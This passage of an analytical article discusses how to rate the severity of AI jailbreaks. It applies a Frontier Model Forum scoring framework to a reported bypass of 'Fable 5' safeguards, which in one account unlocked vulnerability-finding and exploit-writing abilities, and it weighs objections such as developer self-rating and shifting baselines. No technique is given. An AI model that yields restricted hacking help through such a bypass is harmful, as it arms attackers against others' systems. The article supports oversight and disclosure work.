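where *V* and *M* are the shares of companies and models affected, *R* is the share of subjects to which the technique can be adapted, and *F* is the average quality of the output. A method that unlocked every company's model on every subject would score close to 10, even if the answers were all in a public library. A method that fully unlocked the best hacking model, but worked on only one company in five, one model in ten and no other subject, would score 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0 + 0.3) = 3.65. 0DIN's formula is better for measuring how widespread a weakness is, and the Forum's is better for deciding whether a particular jailbreak justifies a recall.

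### Rating the Fable 5 finding

As an illustration, the next table applies the Forum's scores to Amazon's finding. The values between 0 and 3 are rough judgments. The first column follows Anthropic's account. The second follows the press reports that Mondaq summarises, in which the bypass gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits.

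| Score | Anthropic's account | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 2 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 9 |

Someone could presumably use the technique on other codebases, so its scope is probably above zero. It is probably also below 3, because finding a flaw and showing how to exploit it are closely related tasks. Asking a model to fix code takes little skill, but the user would still have to turn the results into an attack. Amazon had the method within two days of the public release, which suggests it wasn't very hard to find, though Amazon's researchers are more skilled than most attackers.

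Reasonable people could move any of these three scores by a point without changing much, but the score for capability gain matters more. On Anthropic's account, it is zero, so the other five points don't matter and the finding gets the lowest rating. On the other account, the finding scores 9 out of 12, high enough to alarm a government.

The framework alone would not have settled the dispute, because the two accounts differ on the facts behind the most important score. But both sides could have used it to decide what to test. They could have agreed on a set of harder programs, tested Fable 5 on them using the bypass, and compared the results with those of models that anyone can use without a jailbreak. However, Anthropic and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence, and officials may not be willing to wait that long for a score while the model stays online.

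### Objections to the framework

The companies that drafted the framework also make the models it rates, and they would benefit from low ratings. The developer is also usually best placed to run the tests behind the capability score, as Anthropic was in June. The scores may still be right, and rival companies have some reason to check one another. But a government would be unwise to accept a developer's score of zero for capability gain on its own model unless someone else had repeated the tests.

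To make such checks easier, Anthropic has promised government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and has said it will tell officials about significant jailbreaks. It has also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that researchers need better reporting channels across the industry. The Fable 5 case supports this argument, because the finding led to a government order before the parties had agreed on what it showed.

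The framework covers only hacking, so it doesn't rate a jailbreak that yields help with a biological weapon. Extending it to such cases would be difficult, because a tester can run an exploit on an isolated computer to see whether it works but can't safely check whether instructions for a pathogen are correct. The four scores also leave out what the model is connected to, although the same jailbreak could be trivial in a chat window and serious in an assistant that can read a company's files. Kumari reports that Microsoft would judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data.

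The most difficult problem is that the baseline for measuring capability gain changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have received a high rating. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This makes sense if the aim is to measure what an attacker gains now.

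But a relative score can hide a gradual increase in danger. Suppose each new model, once jailbroken, is 10% more useful to attackers than the best one they already have. Each jailbreak gets a low score because it adds little, but ten of them in a row multiply attackers' ability by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. One company's weak safeguards can also lower the ratings of jailbreaks of other companies' models, because attackers who can easily use that company's model gain less from breaking another.

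Before the Frontier Model Forum drafted the framework, its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had called the choice of a baseline an open question in setting risk thresholds for AI models. One partial remedy would be to publish an absolute measure beside the relative score, such as the share of a fixed set of hacking tasks that the jailbroken model completes. A company could still give a jailbreak a low rating because other models are just as capable, but anyone could see how capable all the models had become.
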